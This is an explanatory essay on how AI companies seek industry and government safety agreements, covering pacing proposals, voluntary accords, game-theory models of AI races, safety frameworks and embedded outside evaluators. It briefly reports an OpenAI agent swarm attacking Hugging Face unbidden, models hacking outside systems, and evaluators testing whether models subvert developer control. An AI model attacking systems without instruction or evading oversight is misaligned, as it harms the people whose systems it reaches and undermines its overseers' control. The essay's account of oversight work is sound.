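# How AI companies try to bring rivals and governments into safety agreements

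## What AI companies would agree on, and what gives one of them influence

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities. Within nine hours, senior figures at three competing companies, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, publicly endorsed the idea. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the four companies as rivals that rarely agree on anything.

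Their agreement is an example of a wider strategy. Some AI companies hold that one firm cannot make advanced AI safe through its own good conduct, because others will keep building the same technology. Such a firm therefore tries to draw competitors and governments into a safety agreement. This is any arrangement in which several companies, with or without governments, accept common limits or duties that aim to reduce risks from AI. The firm cannot give its competitors orders, but it may have the best model or staff whom everyone wants to hire. The question is whether it can use such advantages to establish rules that rivals also follow.

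### The companies and who speaks for them

The most important companies here are the frontier companies, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Anthropic makes the Claude models. Amodei and several colleagues founded it after leaving OpenAI at the end of 2020. In March 2025 he said at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, that they had not felt OpenAI's leadership was taking the dangers seriously (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). So the rivalry between the two firms has been partly about safety from the beginning. Altman runs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Musk heads SpaceX, whose AI business, SpaceXAI, used to be the separate company xAI.

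Google's position is harder to infer from one person's statements. Hassabis co-founded its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and led it until he stepped down as chief executive in a restructuring in August 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, linked the change to delayed models and several prominent departures. Hassabis now chairs the laboratory and is chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. According to Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul*, Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs the laboratory, and Sundar Pichai remains chief executive of Alphabet. Hassabis was speaking as an eminent scientist inside the company when he wrote that Amodei's direction was correct, and it is unclear how far his statement commits the people who now run it.

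Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, is the main dissenter. He wrote that every laboratory already has the responsibility and the incentive to move at a safe pace, and that companies face "significant liability" for harm, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). His refusal matters more because Meta's Muse models had reached the frontier by October, as Forlini reported in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* (2026). A limit on four companies would still change what those four do, so Forlini's comment that coordination is doomed once one party refuses to comply is too strong as a general rule, but it explains why the other companies cannot ignore Meta.

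Nvidia, under Jensen Huang, matters for a different reason: it sells the chips on which much of the industry trains and runs its models.

### Pacing, and what else is on offer

The four men endorsed pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes that companies keep training models but take enough time to align them (make them behave as their developers intend) and build safeguards, with outside evaluators confirming the work. He thinks little of the calls for a pause that campaigners made in 2023. The models of that time were so weak, he wrote, that studying their dangers was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are worth studying, and he believes that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels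 of capability could greatly reduce the risk. None of this specifies how much companies should slow down, and Berkowitz said at the time that it was not yet clear whether they agreed on what "slow" means.

The urgency comes mainly from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable AI systems. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models now produce most of the code at the leading AI companies, though four years earlier they could barely write a sensible line. By September he was attributing a drastic acceleration since about the summer to recursive self-improvement. If each generation of models shortens the work of building the next, there is less time to test models that are more capable.

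Amodei's other reason was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being told to. The damage was small, but he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that was no better aligned could take over much of the internet.

Zuckerberg shares part of this worry. He warned against racing towards recursive self-improvement and recommended that companies devote most of their computing power to serving users instead. He disagrees with Amodei about whether each company can do this on its own.

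Amodei proposed three measures. The first is embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access to a company much like an employee's. They would have offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). It also reported that Altman called the idea great and said OpenAI would follow. The second is common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress for frontier companies in democratic countries. The third is for democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones, chiefly China.

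AI companies support outside auditing much more widely than limits on how fast they develop AI. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of voluntary commitments that includes outside evaluators and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and self-police. Meta signed about two weeks after Zuckerberg had distanced the company from a coordinated slowdown, so a company can evidently accept inspection while refusing to slow down.

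### Forms of agreement, from weakest to strongest

Companies could put any of this into several legal shapes, and the choice decides how much a signature is worth.

| Form | Whom it binds | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel public statements | Nobody | Nobody, though critics can point to a reversal |
| Voluntary commitments | The companies that sign, by their word alone | No court or regulator directly; press, staff and customers can apply pressure |
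| Shared technical standards | The companies that adopt them | A standards body that can withhold approval, or customers who insist on it |
| Contracts between companies | The parties | The other parties, through the courts |
| National law | Every company within its scope, willing or not | Regulators, prosecutors and courts |
| Agreements between states | Governments, which must then bind their own companies | Other governments, through inspection, pressure or withdrawal |

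The endorsements of 12 September belong in the top row. They committed nobody to anything, but they had some use because a company that would slow down only if others did too learned that several others might be willing.

The White House Accord is one step up. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, classed it as self-regulation, and The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) pointed out that it states no consequences for a company that ignores it. Earlier promises had the same gap. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) assesses several systems of AI governance, including the commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul, and the companies' own safety policies. It credits the frontier companies with spending more on safety than any law required,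 but finds that no institution could compel one of them to change, delay or withdraw a model. US consumer law may offer a partial remedy. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, has brought hundreds of cases over statements in privacy policies, most of which ended in settlements, and it could try to treat a broken safety promise in the same way. This would work only against a company that had misled its customers, so one that had promised little would be unaffected.

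Shared standards help by making promises precise. Two companies may both pledge to test for dangerous capabilities but run tests so different that nobody can compare the results. A common standard specifies which test to run and what counts as failing it. Vague commitments have been a problem. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which scored 16 companies on their public record, concluded that future commitments need clear definitions and a way for the public to check whether companies are keeping them. Only nine of the 16 earned credit on the promise to share information with other companies, even though keeping it takes little effort. A standard still binds only those who adopt it, unless a government or a large customer makes it compulsory.

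A contract gives an injured party both a motive and a means to enforce the terms. But competition law may forbid competitors to agree to hold back a product. Amodei acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. Altman said that OpenAI did not have to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law. The two positions are compatible if Altman meant the precautions that each company takes for itself, rather than a joint cap on the speed of training.

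National law is the first form on the list that can bind a company without its consent, so it is the first that could solve the problem of Meta. In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a possible US statute with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits. Amodei had earlier compared such evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objected that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them. The objection is sound on enforcement, because an evaluator without legal backing cannot make a company act on a breach. Such an evaluator can still discover and report one, which is more than most voluntary commitments have provided for.

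A country's laws apply only within its borders, and some frontier developers are Chinese. Amodei ranked the possible agreements between states by difficulty. A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. He models the speed limit on the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but let each side keep its deterrent. No court has authority over the parties to such a treaty, so each has to be able to check on the other.

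### What one company can bring to bear

The most visible source of influence is a technical lead. Amodei holds that a company can start a race to the top, in which rivals copy its good safety practices to compete for staff, customers and reputation, and that the effect is stronger when the company is ahead. Anthropic had some claim to that position in September 2026. Karpf (2026), a critic of the company's plans, wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that it was winning the race, with two profitable quarters in a row. But Amodei conceded that being ahead also accelerates the field, and Meta caught up within a month or so, which suggests that a lead can disappear quickly.

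Frontier companies also have private evidence about risk, because they see their models fail before anyone else does. Amodei shared some of it in his September essay, writing that Anthropic had had incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack, though less severe. Such admissions are persuasive partly because they hurt the company that makes them, so they are likely to be rare. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Embedded evaluators would give companies less control over what is disclosed, since the evaluators could also report failures.

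Because AI researchers are scarce, a company can use recruitment to influence its rivals. Amodei says that when a candidate accepts a job because of some responsible practice at Anthropic, he asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down why they chose it. After a few such messages, he says, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, but it is his own account, and he doesn't name the practices or the companies. Scarcity also gives researchers influence over their own employers. ABC News noted that the September consensus followed the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned publicly that the technology threatened humanity.

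Access to heads of government is easier to document. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026) lists the executives who met President Trump around the signing of the Accord: Musk, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Pichai, Huang, and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. Amodei was included even though he was, in Basu's description, a bogeyman to Trump's movement. But access did not win him the argument. He told reporters that the pact was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility. Access is a weak advantage when opponents of a slowdown have it too, as Huang did when he sat next to the president.

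Amodei says that customers sometimes respond to good practice much as recruits do, but he gives no example. Among suppliers, Nvidia joined the Accord and took on the same commitments as the companies that buy its chips. A supplier on which a whole industry depends could in principle hold its customers to a limit, but doing so would go against its commercial interest. Huang also advised AI companies to "run as fast as they can". *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) presents this remark alongside Zuckerberg's similar view.

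The remaining source of influence is a credible offer of restraint. Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, just before ChatGPT appeared, because it was unsure of the model's safety and did not want to start a race. Amodei told the CFR audience that the delay had real commercial consequences, which make the example more credible. Meta also delayed its Muse agent for several months, and Zuckerberg said the company "didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would".

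The criticism was of the conditional commitment, a promise to act if, and only if, named others do the same. Such a promise is easy to make because it requires nothing until the others accept, which also makes it easy to doubt. Anthropic's offer to admit embedded evaluators was unconditional, but Amodei's limits on the rate of progress depend on coordination, and sceptics focused on that dependence. Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their appeal was a bid for regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to serve its own interests. Karpf observed that Amodei, despite his alarm, had not delayed Anthropic's public share sale, whereas Altman had postponed OpenAI's, citing safety work. Anthropic had already explained why it would not simply stop. Downes (2026), in a commentary on *We Must Pace the Frontier*, relays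 the explanation second-hand: a pause by one laboratory would change which laboratory leads without starting the wider deliberation that the company thinks is missing.

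## Why one company's restraint is not enough

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development, and said that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any laboratory from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described the problem in terms of game theory: AI may be safer if everyone slows down together, but anyone who slows down alone risks losing.

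This is a collective action problem, in which everyone would do better if all cooperated, but each party expects to do better by not cooperating. Some of these problems are much easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma. What a company should work on to get an agreement depends on which kind of problem the AI companies face.

### A worked game

Suppose each company either paces or races, and its payoff depends on whether all its rivals pace. The numbers here are illustrative.

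| Outcome for one company | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone paces | 4 | 4 |
| It races while the others pace | 3 | 5 |
| Everyone races | 2 | 2 |
| It paces while a rival races | 0 | 0 |

The stag hunt takes its name from hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each could catch a hare alone. Let p be the chance that all the rivals pace. A company that paces gets 4 if all its rivals pace and nothing if any of them races, so pacing is worth 4p on average. A company that races gets 3 if all its rivals pace and 2 otherwise, so racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Pacing is better only if 4p > p + 2, which means p must be greater than 2/3.

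Two-thirds sounds modest, but it is the chance that every rival paces. With five rivals who decide independently, the company must trust each of them at about 92%, since 0.92 multiplied by itself five times is roughly 2/3. One rival whose choice is a coin toss makes pacing a bad bet, however reliable the other four are. (The game exaggerates a little, because it treats one racing rival as being as harmful as five.)

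If the reward for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 3p + 2. Pacing is then better only if p is greater than 2, which is impossible because p is a probability. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust cannot solve it, because even a company certain that its rivals would pace would get 5 by racing and only 4 by pacing.

A leading company can try to change three things. The first is what rivals believe about each other, which it can influence by, for instance, announcing that it is willing to slow down. This helps only in the stag hunt. It can also make being left behind less harmful, perhaps by sharing safety tools with companies that hold back. Raising that payoff from 0 to 1 lowers the trust required in the stag hunt from 2/3 to 1/2, which with five rivals means about 87% trust in each. But it doesn't change the choice of a company in the prisoner's dilemma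 that already expects the others to pace. To change that choice, the leader has to reduce the gain from breaking away, for example by persuading large customers to refuse models that nobody outside has tested. Cutting the gain from 5 to 3 turns the prisoner's dilemma back into the stag hunt.

### Promises that depend on others

Conditional commitments work well in the stag hunt. Suppose six companies each promise to pace if and only if the other five promise the same. If anyone refuses, the promise lapses, and a company that signed gets the 2 it would have had anyway instead of risking 0. If everyone signs, each company gets 4 and has no reason to break away for 3, so a company can sign without first being 92% confident in each rival.

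In the prisoner's dilemma, each signatory gains a point by secretly racing once the others have slowed down, and the condition in the promise does not remove that gain. An enforceable contract could remove it, as could verification that let rivals detect a breach and resume racing before the violator benefited.

The condition also lets any named company block the agreement by declining to sign. Leaving a company such as Meta off the list would remove its veto, but would again expose the signatories to a rival that races.

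Leaders of two of the companies have said they would accept such a bargain in principle. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Amodei said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin*, a paper by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), starts from this exchange and examines why such an agreement is so hard to get.

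In one model, two firms can each stop developing permanently, but each fears the other is a type that never stops. One firm can stop first and hope the other follows when it hears the news, or both can stop on an agreed date. Faster news makes stopping first more attractive, but it also tempts a firm to ignore the agreed date and keep developing until it has confirmed that its rival stopped.

In one numerical example, each firm believes there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is the type that would ever stop. When news travels slowly, the firms can still stop together. At intermediate speeds, the temptation to wait and check prevents this, and disaster is certain. When news travels very fast, stopping first becomes worthwhile. Cooperation is possible with so little trust because endless racing always ends in disaster in this model, so even a small chance of avoiding it is worth taking.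 Firms that made a conditional commitment with a common start date would face the same temptation to wait and check.

### Enmity, numbers and knowledge of rivals

The best-known formal model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so choosing more safety makes a team less likely to win. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

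A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the rival. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large μ means that skill matters much more than skimping on safety.

When none of the n teams knows any team's capability, even its own, a team that reduces its safety level s by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. With enmity e, winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those it has added ε to the chance of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), so every team chooses that safety level, or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. More enmity or more teams therefore means less safety.

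The model has similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set at 2, they give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, knowing more about teams' capabilities usually raises the danger. A leader has a reason to cut safety if it sees a rival close behind, and can be careful if it sees a wide gap. But when skill matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. Extra teams can also reduce the risk if each knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot.

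This result seems to weigh against companies opening up to each other, but it comes from a model in which teams choose once and cannot respond to what they learn. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms watch each other and adjust their speed continuously, and it reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. If a firm can hide its internal models until it deploys them, it can build a lead before its rival reacts, which makes pacing harder to sustain. This setup seems closer to the real industry, because AI companies release new models every few months and respond to each other's releases.

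Even so, openness can put a company at a competitive disadvantage. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) examines the case of a laboratory that finds a dangerous capability and can publish a warning. The warning helps defenders, but it may also reveal the laboratory's progress to a competitor, which may then speed up. The most advanced laboratories have the most to lose from this, so they stay silent more often.

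Ding's example is Anthropic's disclosure in April 2026 that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview model had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Public records do not show whether the warning changed OpenAI's plans. In Ding's model, voluntary warnings still reduce the risk of an accident on balance, provided that the laboratory's only reward for publishing is a lower risk of an accident that would also hurt it. If an outside body pays for warnings, they are no longer guaranteed to reduce the risk.

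### What makes cooperation more likely

Three researchers at OpenAI took a more practical approach. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, identified five factors that make a company more likely to develop AI responsibly in the expectation that others will too:

- high trust that the others will cooperate
- a large shared upside if everyone cooperates
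- low exposure, meaning a small loss for a company that cooperates alone
- low advantage, meaning a small gain from exploiting the others' cooperation
- a large shared downside if nobody cooperates

In the worked game, p represents trust and the payoffs represent the other four factors. In the stag hunt, improving any one of those four by one point lowers the required trust from 2/3 to 1/2. In the prisoner's dilemma, a company that is sure its rivals will pace will do the same only if the shared upside grows or the advantage shrinks.

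Trust and incentives also affect each other. If one company visibly trusts another more, the other has reason to trust it more in return. Suspicion can build in the same way. Close competition increases the gain from breaking an agreement, so Meta's arrival at the frontier probably made an agreement harder to reach as well as more necessary.

Drug companies also profit from being early. Askell and colleagues argue that these companies don't race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and customers have made unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. If they are right, an AI company may help cooperation most by supporting rules that make its own failures costly.

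They assume at least a moderate advantage to being first, which they admit may not exist in AI. They also treat cooperation as all or nothing and model the companies as playing the game only once. Repeated dealings make cooperation easier, since a company that cheats can expect retaliation later.

### Is it really a prisoner's dilemma?

An uncontrolled AI system would harm the company that built it along with everyone else. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that this can make the race a stag hunt, a game in which each side wants to do what the other does. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50% if a company builds superintelligent AI first, 60% if its competitor does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the competitor is going to rush, the company has a reason to rush too. If the competitor is not, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, and few prizes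 are worth that. Assuming that the other side will race can therefore bring about the race.

The worked game gives the same result. Suppose that any race harms every company by two points, whether or not that company takes part. In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoff then falls from 5 to 3 for racing alone, from 2 to 0 when everyone races, and from 0 to −2 for being left behind. Pacing now has the higher expected payoff if p exceeds 2/3, the same threshold as in the stag hunt.

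*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes the opposite view, arguing that the harm from failure appears in every player's payoffs, so it cancels out and the fear of being beaten determines what each player does. The arithmetic is correct if the harm is the same in all four outcomes, since subtracting two points from each doesn't change how they compare. But the harm would be the same only if pacing together did nothing to reduce the risk. That could be true if someone outside the agreement raced anyway, though it is much less plausible if the agreement covers everyone near the frontier.

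*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models how large the danger must be for two competing firms to pace themselves instead of racing. Disaster becomes possible when capability gets ahead of safety, and it permanently ends both firms' profits. If the risk from racing is below a lower cutoff, the firms can only race. If it is above a higher cutoff, pacing is stable and permanent racing is not. Between the two cutoffs, either can happen.

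In one of the paper's examples, with cutoffs of 0.5 and 1 and a risk of 0.9, both firms would prefer pacing. But if the rival is set on racing, the leader earns 0.3396 by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing, so it races too. Faster progress in safety research favours pacing, which suggests that a company can make an agreement more likely by publishing safety work its rivals can use.

All this assumes that companies see the danger and respond to it. Carlsmith warns that a company that doesn't believe in the risk may race whatever the others do, and may not even want a general slowdown. A little experimental evidence suggests that people respond to their position in the race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, and found that falling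 behind drove unsafe choices. The data did not support their preregistered comparison between levels of risk. Playing an experimental game is very different from running a company, but the result is a reason to doubt that greater danger will produce restraint by itself.

### What a company achieves by slowing down alone

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing laboratories that share the risk of a catastrophe and examines what one of them can achieve alone. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, each laboratory devotes half its computing power to making models more capable, the period lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

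A laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the danger enough. Under a common rule, the delay must cut cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points to offset the loss from waiting. A racing laboratory requires a cut of about 8.3 points. It counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, so it needs three times the reduction, or 0.75 points, to offset the same loss. The chance of winning a commercial prize by arriving early adds another 7.5. A voluntary pledge on speed would therefore not hold, because each laboratory would gain by breaking it.

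If one laboratory cuts its capability research almost to nothing, its two rivals reduce theirs only from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If all three made the same cut, the chance would fall to 6%, so one laboratory acting alone achieves 27% of the reduction that all three could achieve together.

These numbers describe a scenario. The model does not show that laboratories will race, because Gan set the strength of competition so that they would devote half their computing power to capability research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no level of competition produces that split. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10%, but those estimates do not assume such rapid development. The comparison between acting alone and acting together is more useful than any single percentage.

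A fall of 18 percentage points in the chance of catastrophe is very large, even if a common rule would achieve far more. This also supports those who say that a company able to slow down should do so whether or not others do. In a separate model, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the risk falls from 80% to 29% if the leader pauses alone while safety research continues, though a follower overtakes the leader after about 12 months. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race and that advocates of racing may overestimate its benefits, so restraint can be in a company's own interest.

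Carlsmith distinguishes two ways a company can slow down alone. It can "burn a lead", using its head start for safety work without falling behind. The company sacrifices little this way, but it gains only as much time as it is ahead. Or it can drop out and let others pass. It might do so because it refuses to be the one that risks destroying humanity, even if someone else will, or because it wants to act as it hopes everyone in its position would.

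By Gan's formula for the contest, a laboratory that stops almost completely cuts its chance of winning the commercial prize from one in three to about 1%. It could put its staff and chips into safety research that benefits everyone, but it would have no say in how its rivals train later models.

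## Leading by example

A company that stays at the frontier keeps some influence over how its rivals behave. The race to the top is a theory of how to use that influence, and Amodei explained it in full in November 2026. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's founders believed they could reduce the risk from every company's models as well as their own. Competition for staff was one way to do this. Other companies could also use the safety techniques Anthropic published, and published risk analyses would help the public oversee the whole industry.

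Amodei sees something like Adam Smith's invisible hand when recruits tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He thinks people underestimate this effect because nobody coordinates it. He also says "race to the top" does not mean building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI, though the phrase is commonly read that way.

The theory works best for the leading company, although Amodei says that a company further back also has some influence. A company that believes the theory therefore has a reason to compete for the lead. Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the field, so competing for the lead can add to the danger the company wants to reduce. He says that Anthropic has made many mistakes but that its record validates the strategy. Two practices have spread widely enough to test that claim.

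### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's published policy saying which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September under the name Responsible Scaling Policy. It consisted of if-then rules. For example, if a model could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards against misuse and theft.

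OpenAI followed Anthropic by publishing its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its own framework in May 2024. Later that May, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Four more companies joined the promise afterwards, and by March 2025 METR counted twelve frameworks, nine of them published after the Seoul promise. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had still not published a framework, including Mistral in France and Zhipu in China.

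The followers copied the policy's outline more faithfully than its most demanding parts. In the December 2025 edition of *Common Elements*, METR found safeguards for released models and some form of accountability in all twelve frameworks. Eleven companies committed to protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. But only eight stated conditions under which they would halt development, and only seven committed to tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities. Amazon and xAI had conditions for halting a release but none for halting development. Cohere's framework focused on harms such as malware and discriminatory output, so counting frameworks overstates how much the companies agreed on.

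Companies have also loosened their frameworks, and Anthropic was early in this too. The first version of its framework let it relax its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, extended the exception to cases where any developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, traces this history. OpenAI added a similar exception in April 2025 for cases where a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the danger. We don't know whether OpenAI took the idea from Anthropic, but companies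 can copy a leader's exceptions at least as easily as its safeguards.

### What became of the promise to pause

The largest revision, version 3.0, came on 24 February 2026. It dropped a requirement that Anthropic pause training if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures. The original rules had required this "implicitly", in wording quoted by PC Gamer. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

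Anthropic (2026) explained the change partly by assessing how well its theory had worked. It counted the similar frameworks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind as a success, along with the filters against weapons-related requests that it had built to meet its own rules. Its other hopes had mostly failed. It had expected that evidence of a model crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act, but the evidence was ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing did not show that it was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. The US government, meanwhile, had shifted its focus towards competitiveness. Some of the strictest safeguards were also beyond what any single company could achieve. The research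 institute RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it "cannot commit" to doing the latter alone. All that remains of the promise to pause is two conditional commitments in an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Both concern "highly capable" models, which could replace Anthropic's research staff or dramatically accelerate AI progress.

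- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

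Neither commitment covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is the situation that makes an agreement necessary. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. This gap already matters in practice. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. OpenAI and Google sell models of comparable strength, so Anthropic would have difficulty showing that no competitor was close.

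Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favourably. They think dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. But the promise to pause had always been conditional because of its exceptions, and it gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold with burdensome consequences. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary, similarly argues that openly abandoning a commitment shows more integrity than silently breaking it later.

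That is a fair defence of Anthropic's honesty, but it offers little support for the theory. An actual pause would have been a sacrifice, and therefore a credible signal that the danger was serious. Williams and Freund also worry that companies which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own. Anthropic added regular public Risk Reports to compensate, which the other companies might not copy.

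One new clause in Anthropic's own rules supports a race to the top. If a competitor introduces a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay a model to do so.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders used to do much of their testing on finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model may do serious damage while a company is using it internally. The risk also depends on how well the company monitors its models, which a tester cannot judge from the model alone.

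Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already given METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). On 12 September, Anthropic pledged to make outside evaluators' access permanent. Evaluators would work inside the company with the same access as its own risk-assessment teams and could publish without its editorial control, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. Amodei wanted them to check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models. Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would follow.

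Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that outsiders need access because the company cannot publish safety-relevant information that would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators should have expertise in frontier models and hold no equity in the company they assess. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six METR staff received company equipment and workspace. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, emphasized that the company cannot veto their conclusions. However, it retains some editorial control because it can require redactions.

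On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models. The terms of the agreements differ a good deal.

| Assessor | What it can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access for six staff, on a continuing basis | Its risk assessments. Anthropic can redact non-public information but cannot veto a report |
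| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, with a test of its monitoring planned | Its findings, after any redactions of confidential information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control; six staff for four months | Two reports. OpenAI can request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests and a handful of models; six weeks | A report on released models only, after any redactions |
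| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

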